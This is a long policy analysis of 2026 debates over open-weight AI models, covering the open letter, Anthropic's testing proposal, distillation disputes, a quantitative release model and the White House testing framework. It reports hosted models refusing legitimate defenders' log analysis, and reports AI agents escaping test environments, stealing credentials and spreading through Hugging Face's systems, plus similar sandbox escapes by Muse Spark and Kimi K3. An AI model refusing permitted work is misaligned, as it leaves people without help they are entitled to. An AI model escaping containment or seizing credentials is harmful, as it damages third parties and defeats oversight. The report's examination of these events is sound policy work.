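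The safety record of open-source software comes from projects that publish everything a programmer needs to rebuild them. That record applies more closely to OLMo, whose developer publishes the data and code as well as the weights, than to a model released as weights alone. The signatories define an open-weight model as one that anyone can download, inspect, modify and run, and do not ask developers to disclose more.

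The signatories also want safeguards "tied to real and demonstrated harms". This works reasonably well for a hosted model, which the provider can correct or withdraw once someone demonstrates the harm, but badly for published weights because by then, as the signatories concede, the developer no longer controls the model.

### Whether buyers keep control

The claim about control is the best supported of those concerning trust, because no supplier can withdraw a downloaded copy or raise its price.

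In 2026, the US government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models because of Mythos's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to SC Media. Organisations that relied on these models had to find replacements, but those running their own open models did not depend on the government's decision. Governments also worry about relying on foreign suppliers. Ukraine chose Google's open-weight Gemma as the basis for its national language model. In the Tony Blair Institute's paper, Ukraine's acting digital minister equated sovereignty with owning the layer in which a country adapts a model.

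But the Tony Blair Institute warns that adopting open models does not by itself prevent lock-in, because a country may still depend on foreign chips and cloud services. Huawei, for example, has sold DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud services in South Africa. A customer there could download the same weights and run them on another host, which is an advantage over a closed model, but it would still have to move its data and rebuild its connections to other software.

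For some organisations, trust also means having someone to hold responsible. Hospitals, banks and public bodies often need a supplier that will document how it handles data, answer for failures and compensate them for legal claims. Taboga points out that a downloaded file comes with none of this. A hosting company can offer such terms for an open model, much as companies have long sold support contracts for Linux. The customer then relies on a supplier again, though it can replace that supplier without changing the model.

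### Whether defenders need open weights

The signatories' most urgent argument is that if attackers use advanced AI, cybersecurity defenders need models of comparable ability. Nvidia pressed the point three days later by launching the Open Secure AI Alliance, which wants regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". The alliance's founding members include Thinking Machines.

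The best-known example is Hugging Face's response to the attack by OpenAI's agents. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that the attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the software that processes uploaded data. This let the agents run their own code on a Hugging Face machine. From there they collected passwords and other credentials and spread through several groups of the company's computers over a weekend.

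They left more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face wanted AI agents to read the whole log to reconstruct the attack, but the log contained real attack commands and referred to the stolen credentials. It first sent the material to leading hosted models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Brookings later identified the models as Claude Opus and Fable, citing a Hugging Face account of the investigation. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished the job in hours instead of the days it would normally have taken.

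The incident shows that safeguards on hosted models can obstruct legitimate defenders at a critical moment, and that an open model available in July 2026 could do useful work in place of the hosted ones. A security specialist at Suzu Labs described a similar problem to SC Media, saying he still used an older Claude model because the safeguards on newer ones increasingly blocked legitimate analysis.

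Two accounts cannot show how often this happens or how much damage the delay usually causes. They also don't show that defenders need open models at the frontier, since GLM-5.2 was good enough for the task despite trailing the best closed models by several months on the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests. Hugging Face had the staff and hardware to run a large model at short notice, but a small hospital would not. The company has an interest in the outcome because it hosts open models and signed the letter, but its conclusion was modest. It advised defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an attack, and said the incident was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

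Another possible remedy is to give approved security teams access to developers' most capable models for cyber work, as OpenAI does through Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic does through Project Glasswing. If such a programme had already approved Hugging Face for this kind of analysis, the company might not have needed an open model, although it would still have had to send credentials to an outside provider. How well the programmes work depends on how quickly they admit people and whether they reach organisations without a large security team.

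Commey's model shows why the speed of admission matters. Suppose a developer could either publish a model now or keep it closed, and compare how much publication would add to each group's abilities $t$ years later. It adds more for defenders than for sophisticated attackers if

$$\frac{q_D}{q_S} > e^{-(\lambda_S - \lambda_D)t},$$

where $q$ and $\lambda$ have the same meanings as before, with $D$ for defenders and $S$ for sophisticated attackers. At Commey's baseline rates, the right-hand side after one year is 0.78. Publication would then favour defenders even if the model were somewhat less useful to them. But suppose a trusted-access programme let the average defender in after six months, which makes $\lambda_D = 2$. The right-hand side rises to 2.9, so the model would have to be almost three times as useful to defenders as to attackers.

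The signatories' argument is therefore strongest where hosted providers turn defenders away or take too long to approve them. It also leaves out amateur attackers, even though withholding a model delays them most. Commey compares four policies, from keeping a model closed to publishing it with minimal restrictions, and finds that each is best under some assumptions. A regulator would need to know how many legitimate requests hosted models refuse, how long approval takes, and how many new attackers a release would equip. The Hugging Face incident provides evidence only about refusals, and it is a single case.

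## Anthropic's proposal to test open and closed models alike

Anthropic was the only leading AI lab that declined to sign the open letter of July 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. On 27 July, three days after the letter appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied in a post on the company's website that it had ever sought to ban open-weight models. He asked for mandatory safety tests of every sufficiently capable model, whether or not its developer plans to publish the weights.

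### Three requests instead of a ban

Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" because they cost nothing beyond the computing power needed to run them. He opposes a ban on American companies using Chinese open models because it would address neither of the dangers that worry him most.

His main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build stronger models than the United States and use them for military superiority or to repress its own people. This danger is the same whether or not the weights are public. The most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret and gives to the Chinese army.

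He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thinks that open weights may raise this risk but that a ban on business use would not reduce it, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

Amodei therefore wants governments to:

- stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling
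- deter industrial-scale distillation
- require tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed

The request on chips relies on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve as developers train them with more computing power. China makes few advanced chips, so Amodei argues that it cannot overtake the United States without American ones. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), considers chips the only thing governments can realistically control, because they are scarce and traceable while software can be copied at almost no cost. But chip controls affect only future training, and as Commey notes, they cannot stop a Chinese lab from publishing weights it has already trained.

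Mishcon de Reya also objects that Anthropic sells its models to the US government and defence customers, so Anthropic's complaint is about which state has powerful AI. This is a fair criticism of presenting chip controls as a safety measure, but it does not apply to the proposed tests, which would cover American models too.

### Why biology might favour attackers

Amodei agrees with the letter's signatories, who include Nvidia, that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for some uses and give customers more control. He disputes that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The letter is more cautious than his objections suggest, since it says only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety.

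His counterexample is biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines. A programmer who finds a software flaw with a model's help may be able to fix it the same day, but a vaccine designed with the same model still needs trials, factories and people willing to take it.

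Commey's formula for a defenders' head start shows how much this matters. Suppose defenders need two years on average to prepare ($\mu = 0.5$) and sophisticated attackers find a substitute at the baseline rate of $\lambda = 0.95$ a year. Even if the developer never publishes the weights, the chance that the defenders are ready first is at most

$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda} = \frac{0.5}{0.5+0.95} \approx 34\%.$$

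A private period before release therefore gives much less protection against a new virus than against a software flaw. Withholding such a model would mainly keep it from people who have no other source.

Amodei presents the biology argument as a worry about future models, and the earlier evidence does not show that any model poses this risk yet. In 2024 NTIA found no added help with weapons, and a year later the fine-tuned gpt-oss was still worse than experts at working out why experiments had failed. Amodei wants rigorous tests to settle the question, which is reasonable if they measure both how well a model answers questions and what people can do in a laboratory with its help.

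### The distillation dispute

Anthropic broke down the 16 million exchanges behind its February accusations in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026):

| Developer | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
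| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding agents and tool use |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the developers went through resellers that spread requests across many fake accounts, more than 20,000 in one network. A single request might ask Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which looks harmless. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of the same request arrived tens of thousands of times from coordinated accounts.

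In some requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces training data for a reasoning model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Anthropic attributed the campaigns using internet addresses, payment patterns and details that matched the profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It described this evidence only in general terms, so outsiders cannot check it. In June it made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter to the Senate Banking Committee, according to a CNBC report cited by the website The State of AI. On the White House's accusation about Kimi K3, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that there is no evidence Moonshot trained the model on Anthropic's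 Mythos.

Anthropic argues that the harm from distillation goes beyond lost customers. Copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and distillation lets Chinese developers build better models than their chip supply would otherwise allow. Amodei says distillation can bring them within a few months of the American frontier but not past it.

It is uncertain how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Anthropic attributes a significant part to it. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital replies in *America's Open-Model Paradox* that distillation does not explain the whole lead of Chinese open models, and points to their developers' strong researchers, computing power and base models. The number of exchanges does not settle the question, because it does not measure how much each one improved a model. DeepSeek accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges.

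The letter's signatories compare distillation to the long tradition of building on earlier technology. Anthropic accepts that developers can legitimately distill their own models, and Amodei endorses the signatories' call for targeted rules against unlawful distillation. But Lichtenberg (2026) wrote in Fortune that the industry has long argued over what separates fraud from standard practice.

The law does not settle this either. Mishcon de Reya considers copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition and breach of contract, and finds that none fits cleanly. It thinks breach of contract is usually the strongest claim, but terms of service bind only those who agreed to them, and a developer that bought Claude's answers from a reseller might argue that it never did.

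Critics also say Anthropic is poorly placed to complain, because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books. The settlement undermines any broader claim that learning from other people's work without permission is theft, though it has no bearing on whether Chinese companies used fake accounts.

Sequoia Capital identifies another problem for American open models. Thinking Machines could lawfully train Inkling on data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit developers from using their models' outputs this way. If the government acted only against unauthorised copying of closed models, American developers of open models would still have a reason to train on data from Chinese models.

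Enforcement would often come too late to prevent copying. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026) reports that Anthropic admits it can often identify the accounts involved only after substantial distillation has occurred. Sanctions might deter future campaigns but would not remove what a published model had already learned.

### What counts as "sufficiently capable"

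Amodei's post does not define the term. In a framework published in June, however, Anthropic had asked Congress to require independent tests of models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, according to Quartz (2026). The EU uses the same threshold to presume systemic risk. Under Anthropic's framework, the government could block or delay a release that posed catastrophic risks.

Amodei worries about distillation because it produces strong models with less computing power, so his compute threshold could miss the models that concern him most. Wren, the invented model distilled from Heron, would be exempt, just as it is from the EU's safety duties. A short screening test for smaller models might catch some of these distilled models, but it would extend the rules to more developers.

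Regulators would also have to decide how to test open and closed models alike. If they tested every model as its developer shipped it, an open model could pass because of refusals that anyone can train away. If they tested every model with its refusals removed, a closed model could fail because of abilities its developer can still control by screening requests. The fairest approach would hold both kinds to the same level of risk but test them differently, using altered versions of open models, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Amodei leaves room for this approach, since he says that tests should establish whether open models pose more risk and whether developers can reduce it.

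The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares Anthropic's plan to the American system for approving aircraft, because the government could block or reverse a deployment. If testers missed a problem, the government could order a closed model withdrawn, but it could not recall an open model's weights once people had downloaded them.

Mishcon de Reya thinks a capability threshold with exemptions for smaller developers is the right structure, but it doesn't think AI labs should set the threshold alone. The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's rival proposal gave far more detail on how federal rules would override state laws than on how to measure capabilities, define thresholds or choose assessors. The evaluator OpenAI proposed could not block a release.

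In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules based on capability, including evaluation before deployment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Amodei had said in July that mandatory testing was "close to a consensus," and OpenAI's request largely supports him on the principle, at least with respect to Anthropic's main competitor. The companies' agreement on testing does not settle who sets the pass mark or who can stop a release.

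Tests before release would also miss some dangers. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, began during an internal evaluation at OpenAI, so a rule that applied only at release would not have prevented it.

### Commercial interest and the cost of testing

Anthropic earns its money from closed models, so it would gain from any rule that held back open competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes the accusation of regulatory capture, that large companies use safety rules to entrench themselves. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, is the accusation's most prominent supporter.

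Amodei acknowledges that a ban on Chinese models would shield American companies from competition, and says that this was never his goal. He argued against the ban, which is some evidence for his sincerity. It does not show that the tests he wants would be neutral. In August he wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the largest developers and favour smaller ones, for instance by exempting companies with low revenue or modest spending on training, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

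Commey's analysis separates a lab's interests from society's. A company that earns money from restricted access, but is not harmed when defenders lack access, will prefer more restriction than is good for society. Conversely, a company may publish weights to undercut a rival or set a technical standard while misuse harms other people. The commercial motives of the letter's signatories therefore deserve as much suspicion as Anthropic's.

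The exemption would protect most small teams today, but not an open developer that trains a model just above the threshold. Heron trained on 4,000 chips for 60 days, or 5.8 million chip-hours, which would cost about $12 million if chips rent for $2 an hour. A worst-case test like OpenAI's, which assumed an attacker with millions of dollars of computing power, could increase that cost substantially. A company with billions in revenue could easily afford the same test. The exemption will also cover fewer serious developers as computing gets cheaper, unless Congress or a regulator raises the threshold. Public funding for tests of open models would answer this objection better than a promise to exempt small firms.

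Sacks also predicts that models would wait in line while China adopted no such constraints. He calls the idea a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. *US to evaluate upcoming models*, a May 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also argued that compulsory tests would slow American developers and might help them thwart open-source competitors.

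Kahn replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and that China already regulates some uses of AI more strictly than the United States. The restaurant example is a good answer to the claim that regulation destroys competition, but a weaker answer to the worry about China, because restaurants in San Francisco do not compete with restaurants in Beijing. Amodei accepts that testing must be global to be effective, which means China's government would have to take part.

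### Whom withholding delays

If a test finds a dangerous ability, someone must still decide whether to withhold the model, and for how long. Mishcon de Reya argues that closed weights may gain time but will not change the long-term outcome. How useful that time is depends on who has to wait for access to the model.

Commey's illustrative rates for finding a substitute are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. At those rates, 61% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders would find one within a year, so release adds 39% of the capability for adversaries and 50% for defenders.

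This looks like an argument for release, but opportunists, such as amateur criminals, gain nearly the full capability. Commey therefore weighs

$$\phi_D\,\Delta C_D \quad\text{against}\quad \phi_S\,\Delta C_S + \phi_O\,\Delta C_O + I,$$

where $\Delta C$ is the capability that release adds to defenders ($D$), sophisticated adversaries ($S$) or opportunists ($O$). Each $\phi$ is how much protection or harm a group produces with a unit of capability, and $I$ is the cost of being unable to recall the weights.

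If $\phi_D$ and $\phi_S$ both equal 1, defenders have an advantage of $0.50 - 0.39 = 0.11$. The opportunists gain about 1, so release does more harm than good if they produce more than about a ninth as much harm per unit of capability as defenders prevent. Any harm from being unable to reverse the release lowers that limit. In biology, where protection takes years, $\phi_D$ might be far below 1 over a one-year period, and the advantage could disappear even without the opportunists.

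The 0.11 figure also depends on the assumption that the model is equally useful to attackers and defenders. Commey's own baseline sets its usefulness at 1.10 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders. With those values, adversaries gain 0.43 from release and defenders gain 0.47, which leaves less than half of the defenders' advantage.

Commey includes the longer-term effects by scoring four policies on their benefits minus their harms. The scores are in arbitrary units, so only their order and the gaps between them matter.

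| Policy | Baseline score |
|---|---|
| Defenders first: selected defenders get the model for 1.72 years, then everyone gets the weights with safeguards | −1.067 |
| Immediate release of the weights with safeguards | −1.112 |
| Controlled access through the developer's service, with no release | −1.459 |
| Immediate release of the weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 |

The defenders-first policy wins narrowly. Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommended delay, because it is close to the two-year maximum the calculation allowed. The results for the two policies with safeguards also depend on the assumption that default safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse. That figure may be too high for open weights, since one skilled person can remove the safeguards and repost the model for everyone else.

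Commey also ran the comparison with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release with safeguards ranked best in 43.6% of them, giving defenders access first in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimal restrictions in 6.8%. Those shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access ranked best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. It did best where opportunistic misuse was most harmful, which is the situation Amodei fears in biology.

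Nobody has measured the inputs. Commey lists six gaps:

- how long sophisticated attackers need to find an adequate substitute
- how long different defenders need, and what it costs them
- how long defenders take to turn access into working protection
- how many attackers only a public release would equip, and how much harm they would do
- how much extra protection wider participation produces, and whether attack is cheaper than defence
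- how often hosted models refuse legitimate defenders, and how quickly those defenders can get an exception

The tests Amodei wants could show how useful a model would be to an attacker, which is relevant to the fourth and fifth items. Most of the others require records from companies, hospitals and security teams. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag does not provide the missing rates either, because it compares release dates, not how long any group takes to obtain and use a substitute.

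The lag still matters to the argument. If an equally capable open model that anyone can run appears after five months on average, every group, including opportunists, finds a substitute at a rate of 2.4 a year, and 91% of each group has one after a year. By then, withholding the original model would deny each group only 9% of the capability. Withholding would achieve much more if the developers of the substitutes also had to pass a test. Many of those developers are Chinese, and Amodei thinks limited cooperation with China on AI and biological weapons may be possible because preventing such weapons is also in China's interest.

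## The White House testing framework that leaves out open models

In late July 2026, when Dario Amodei asked for tests of both open and closed models, the Trump administration had almost finished its own testing programme. The programme is voluntary, focuses on hacking ability and excludes open-weight models. The White House kept the programme's terms private, so most of what outsiders know comes from people who described closed meetings to reporters.

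### What the June executive order asks of developers

Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave three departments 60 days to set up a classified test of what AI models can do in cyberattacks, and a voluntary framework through which the government could see the strongest models early.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in intercepting communications, uses the test to decide which models count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body. The Commerce Department, whose testing centre CAISI had already evaluated several Chinese open models, is only consulted. A draft from May did not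 give it even that role, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Under the framework, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model in development is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- help the government choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure

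The order's 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, although press reports often describe it as the period before public release. The order does not limit how long the partners can have the model before everyone else. If a developer gave the government 30 days and its partners another 60, the public would wait 90. BGR Group reports that the May draft allowed the government alone up to 90 days, and that some in the industry had wanted 14.

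The partners' period matters more for security than the government's, because the partners run the systems that need protecting. Even a head start of a few weeks achieved little in Commey's model, and the order does not guarantee the partners any.

Participation is voluntary for developers. The order rules out any mandatory licence or permit for developing, publishing or releasing a model, whereas the 2023 order required some developers to report to the government. Some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, but the May draft already excluded that approach, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

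Trump's order does not mention open weights, but its definition of a covered frontier model does not exclude open models. Its sequence, from government to trusted partners to the public, resembles the staged path that Thinking Machines later proposed for its own models. Other parts of the order help against attackers regardless of which model they use. The order directed officials to form a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs, and it directed the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

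### The Fable 5 shutdown

On 12 June, ten days after creating a voluntary programme, the administration ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had launched Fable 5, its most powerful public model, on 9 June. The company could not practically apply a nationality rule across a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* calls the order the first export control aimed at specific AI models instead of chips.

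Anthropic objected that the order was disproportionate because other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already had the capability that worried officials. It also said the precedent could "halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". About 100 cybersecurity leaders, including Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, asked the government to reverse the order because it had taken the best models away from defenders. The day after the shutdown, the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 and cited the shutdown as evidence that customers could not rely on American models.

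Anthropic's objection is a marginal-risk argument, and The Next Web noted that signatories of the July open letter made much the same case for open weights. Anthropic's argument has some support, since the UK AI Security Institute had seen unusually large jumps in hacking ability from both GPT-5.5 and an early version of Mythos that spring. But the order concerned newer models, which may have been stronger. Anthropic could make the argument without endorsing open weights because it wanted to keep selling access to a model it could still monitor and withdraw.

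The government later worked with Anthropic on the models' security and allowed them back on the market (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). It also worked closely with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave officials early access to a cybersecurity model later that month.

The shutdown made the government's review less voluntary in practice than it had been on 2 June, because companies now knew what the government might do if they skipped it. Industry executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping it would be risky, particularly if a safety problem emerged afterwards.

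It also showed that a closed model is much easier to withdraw than an open one. Officials had to give an order to only one company, which ran both models on servers it controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, it could not have withdrawn them three days later.

### What officials told companies on 4 August

On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, so observers had expected to read the framework. The official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

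Officials went through the framework the next day with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms, according to Forlini. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that they discussed open-source models but doesn't report any conclusions.

The Wall Street Journal gives the fullest account of which models the framework covers. In *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), people familiar with the meeting said officials wanted to test only closed American models with state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity and hacking, as measured by benchmarks. They expected this to affect Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but perhaps not Meta or Elon Musk's SpaceX. They also warned that developers and officials might disagree about what "state of the art" means.

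That phrase could describe either a fixed threshold or one that rises with the best model. Suppose the NSA scores models out of 100, and the best closed model scores 65 in January and 80 in June, when an open model reaches 65. If the threshold is fixed at 60, the open model escapes review in June only because of the exemption. If the threshold rises with the best model, the open model falls short anyway, and the exemption makes no difference until open models catch up. Since the threshold is secret, outsiders cannot tell which rule applies.

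Reporters agreed that American open models were exempt but differed on Chinese ones. The Journal mentioned only open models made by US companies. Three people told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) that the policy would not apply to open-weight models, without limiting this to American ones (*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). According to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, Bloomberg's sources said officials at the meeting had specifically told companies that Chinese open-weight models would not face tests.

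These accounts are compatible. If the framework covers only closed American models, a Chinese open model is outside it twice over. The reported position on 4 August was therefore as follows:

| Type of model | Did officials want to test it? |
|---|---|
| Closed, American, state-of-the-art hacking ability | Yes |
| Closed, American, weaker | No |
| Open-weight, American | No |
| Open-weight, Chinese | No |

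It is less certain whether a later open model could be brought in. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), in which China's state news agency summarizes American press reports, adds that open-weight models exempt at first might have to undergo review if their abilities made a breakthrough. As mentioned earlier, Mitchell also reported that officials were considering including open models. Neither report describes a rule with a date or a threshold, but officials could make the change without issuing a new executive order or telling the public.

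Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The AI Now Institute complains in *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that only the participating companies know the details. Because of the secrecy, a start-up that plans to publish weights cannot find out how close its model is to the threshold, or whether it would keep its exemption after a good result, unless the government chooses to tell it.

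### Why the administration might have exempted open models

The White House did not publicly explain the exemption. The closest thing to an official reason was a statement by Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI. According to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, he hoped it would become "the preferential adoption by planet Earth". Cairncross also told a security conference that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. That argument supports a flexible programme, which the framework already was, and it applies equally to closed models.

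Tech Brew thinks competition with China was probably the main reason, since an exemption might encourage American companies to publish more models. A Chinese developer has little reason to hand an unreleased model to the NSA, so reviewing open models would in practice have delayed American ones while Chinese developers published freely. But not all of the administration's policy promotes open models. A White House technology strategy dated August lists 12 areas of AI but does not mention open weights in its 24 pages, according to Stan (2026) in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*. The strategy's lists are not meant to be complete, and a separate AI plan was still due.

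Tech Brew also suggests that a safety review of open weights would be ineffective because anyone can remove a model's safeguards after downloading it. This is a poor reason to exempt open models from this programme, because the order requires officials to measure hacking ability, which remains when the refusals are gone. Officials could test a version with its refusals already removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

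Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models did not yet match the best American ones. They had good grounds for this in August, since Kimi K3 had trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in the joint British and American test. The gap justifies giving closed models priority while it lasts, but a rule based on the gap would include open models once they caught up.

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributes the exclusion of open models to lobbying by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. He says the industry was fighting proposed restrictions on Chinese models and won more than it needed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump the week before the meeting, which Nvidia staff attended. These contacts are consistent with MacCarthy's account but don't show what persuaded officials.

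### The case for reviewing open models too

MacCarthy agrees that banning open models is a terrible idea, but he argues in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that the reasons for checking closed models also apply to open ones, because publishing the weights is a separate business decision that does not make a model safer.

MacCarthy's best example is Meta. During a cybersecurity test, its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, weeks after it began selling the model. The company planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting that version from tests that its predecessor should face. The comparison is fair in principle, but it is weaker as a criticism of the actual framework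 because the Journal's sources thought Meta's closed models might not be covered either.

He also cites researchers who reported that Kimi K3 escaped its test environment, though without breaking into anyone else's systems. Open models can therefore misbehave in the same way as closed ones, even when nobody is trying to misuse them.

The strongest reason to review open models before release is that nobody can recall them afterwards. The Next Web attributes this argument to Amodei. MacCarthy does not base his case on it, but the Fable 5 shutdown supports it. For an open model, the review before release may be the last point when an order to one company would work.

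MacCarthy accepts that a review has no force unless the government can ban models that fail it. He quotes the journalist Tony Peng's objection that weights spread around the world in minutes and a US ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns and pirated films even though some people still get them, and that most users depend on hosts that American law can reach, such as Hugging Face or a cloud company. A banned model might survive underground, but ordinary companies would avoid it.

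Pressure on cloud companies would restrict access to large models more than small ones. It would put Kimi K3 beyond the reach of most amateurs, but a criminal with a saved copy of the smaller gpt-oss-120b would not need a host.

The developer's nationality also matters. Peng's objection applies fully to a model that a Chinese company has already published, but not to one that an American company can test and, if it fails, never publish. MacCarthy would respond by cooperating with China on narrow dangers such as biological weapons and by requiring models to pass an American review for access to the US market. He thinks the exemption gave away that leverage. The leverage would be considerable over a company that sells hosted access to American customers, but slight over one whose weights bring in no American revenue.

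He is less convincing on safeguards. He answers the complaint that users can strip them from open models by saying that distillation and fine-tuning can remove them from closed models too. But the provider of a closed model keeps other defences. Testing open models with their safeguards removed would answer the complaint better.

### From August to December

By 10 September the White House still had not released the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The administration has announced no change to the exemption since, although the evidence behind it is now different. Bloomberg reported that the testing effort sped up after Anthropic warned in April that Mythos was good at finding software flaws. The House Homeland Security Committee cited a finding that Z.ai's newest open model can now build complete attacks about as well as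 the early Mythos. If that finding is right, the government has no plan to test an open model with the ability that alarmed it in a closed one.

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed a separate accord, which is also non-binding. It concerns how the companies supervise themselves. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, and they met officials on 3 December to set the first deadlines. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, counts four goals with deadlines, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the details from the White House statement:

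- by 31 December 2026, form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for checking that models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum standards for internal controls in place, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance

The announced deadlines apply to both open and closed models, so an auditor at Meta or Nvidia could examine a model that the company intends to publish. Such an audit would catch some dangers the August framework misses, including a model that breaks out during training or testing, as OpenAI's agents did. The accord does not cover Moonshot, Z.ai or Thinking Machines, which did not sign it, and a company's internal controls no longer apply once someone else downloads the weights.

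No open-weight model is publicly known to have gone through the framework. A developer could have submitted one without anyone announcing it, but exempt companies have little reason to submit their models. Once an open model is available, the government can also test it without the developer's cooperation, as CAISI did with Kimi K3 in July.

Outsiders now learn less from those tests. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported in June on a directive that curbed CAISI's work, and in August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that it had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of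 its British counterpart's. Two former officials told AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people outside government thought closer ties to the president might bring the centre more money and influence, while critics feared officials would soften its findings to please the industry.

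## Two American plans to promote open models

Exempting open models from the White House's tests makes weights easier to publish, but it doesn't give a closed lab a reason to publish any. Two plans from late 2026 would go further. A bill in the House of Representatives would have the Commerce Department promote American open models. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, wants Congress to protect AI labs from antitrust law if they publish weights regularly.

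### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman from Colorado, introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, H.R. 10152, on 27 August 2026. His office sets out its main provisions in *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026). The Commerce Department would have to:

- identify and address whatever keeps people from adopting American open models
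- work with American companies, including start-ups, to spread those models
- assess the risks of models from foreign adversaries
- publish its findings, and compare those models with American open ones on adoption, cost, capabilities and performance

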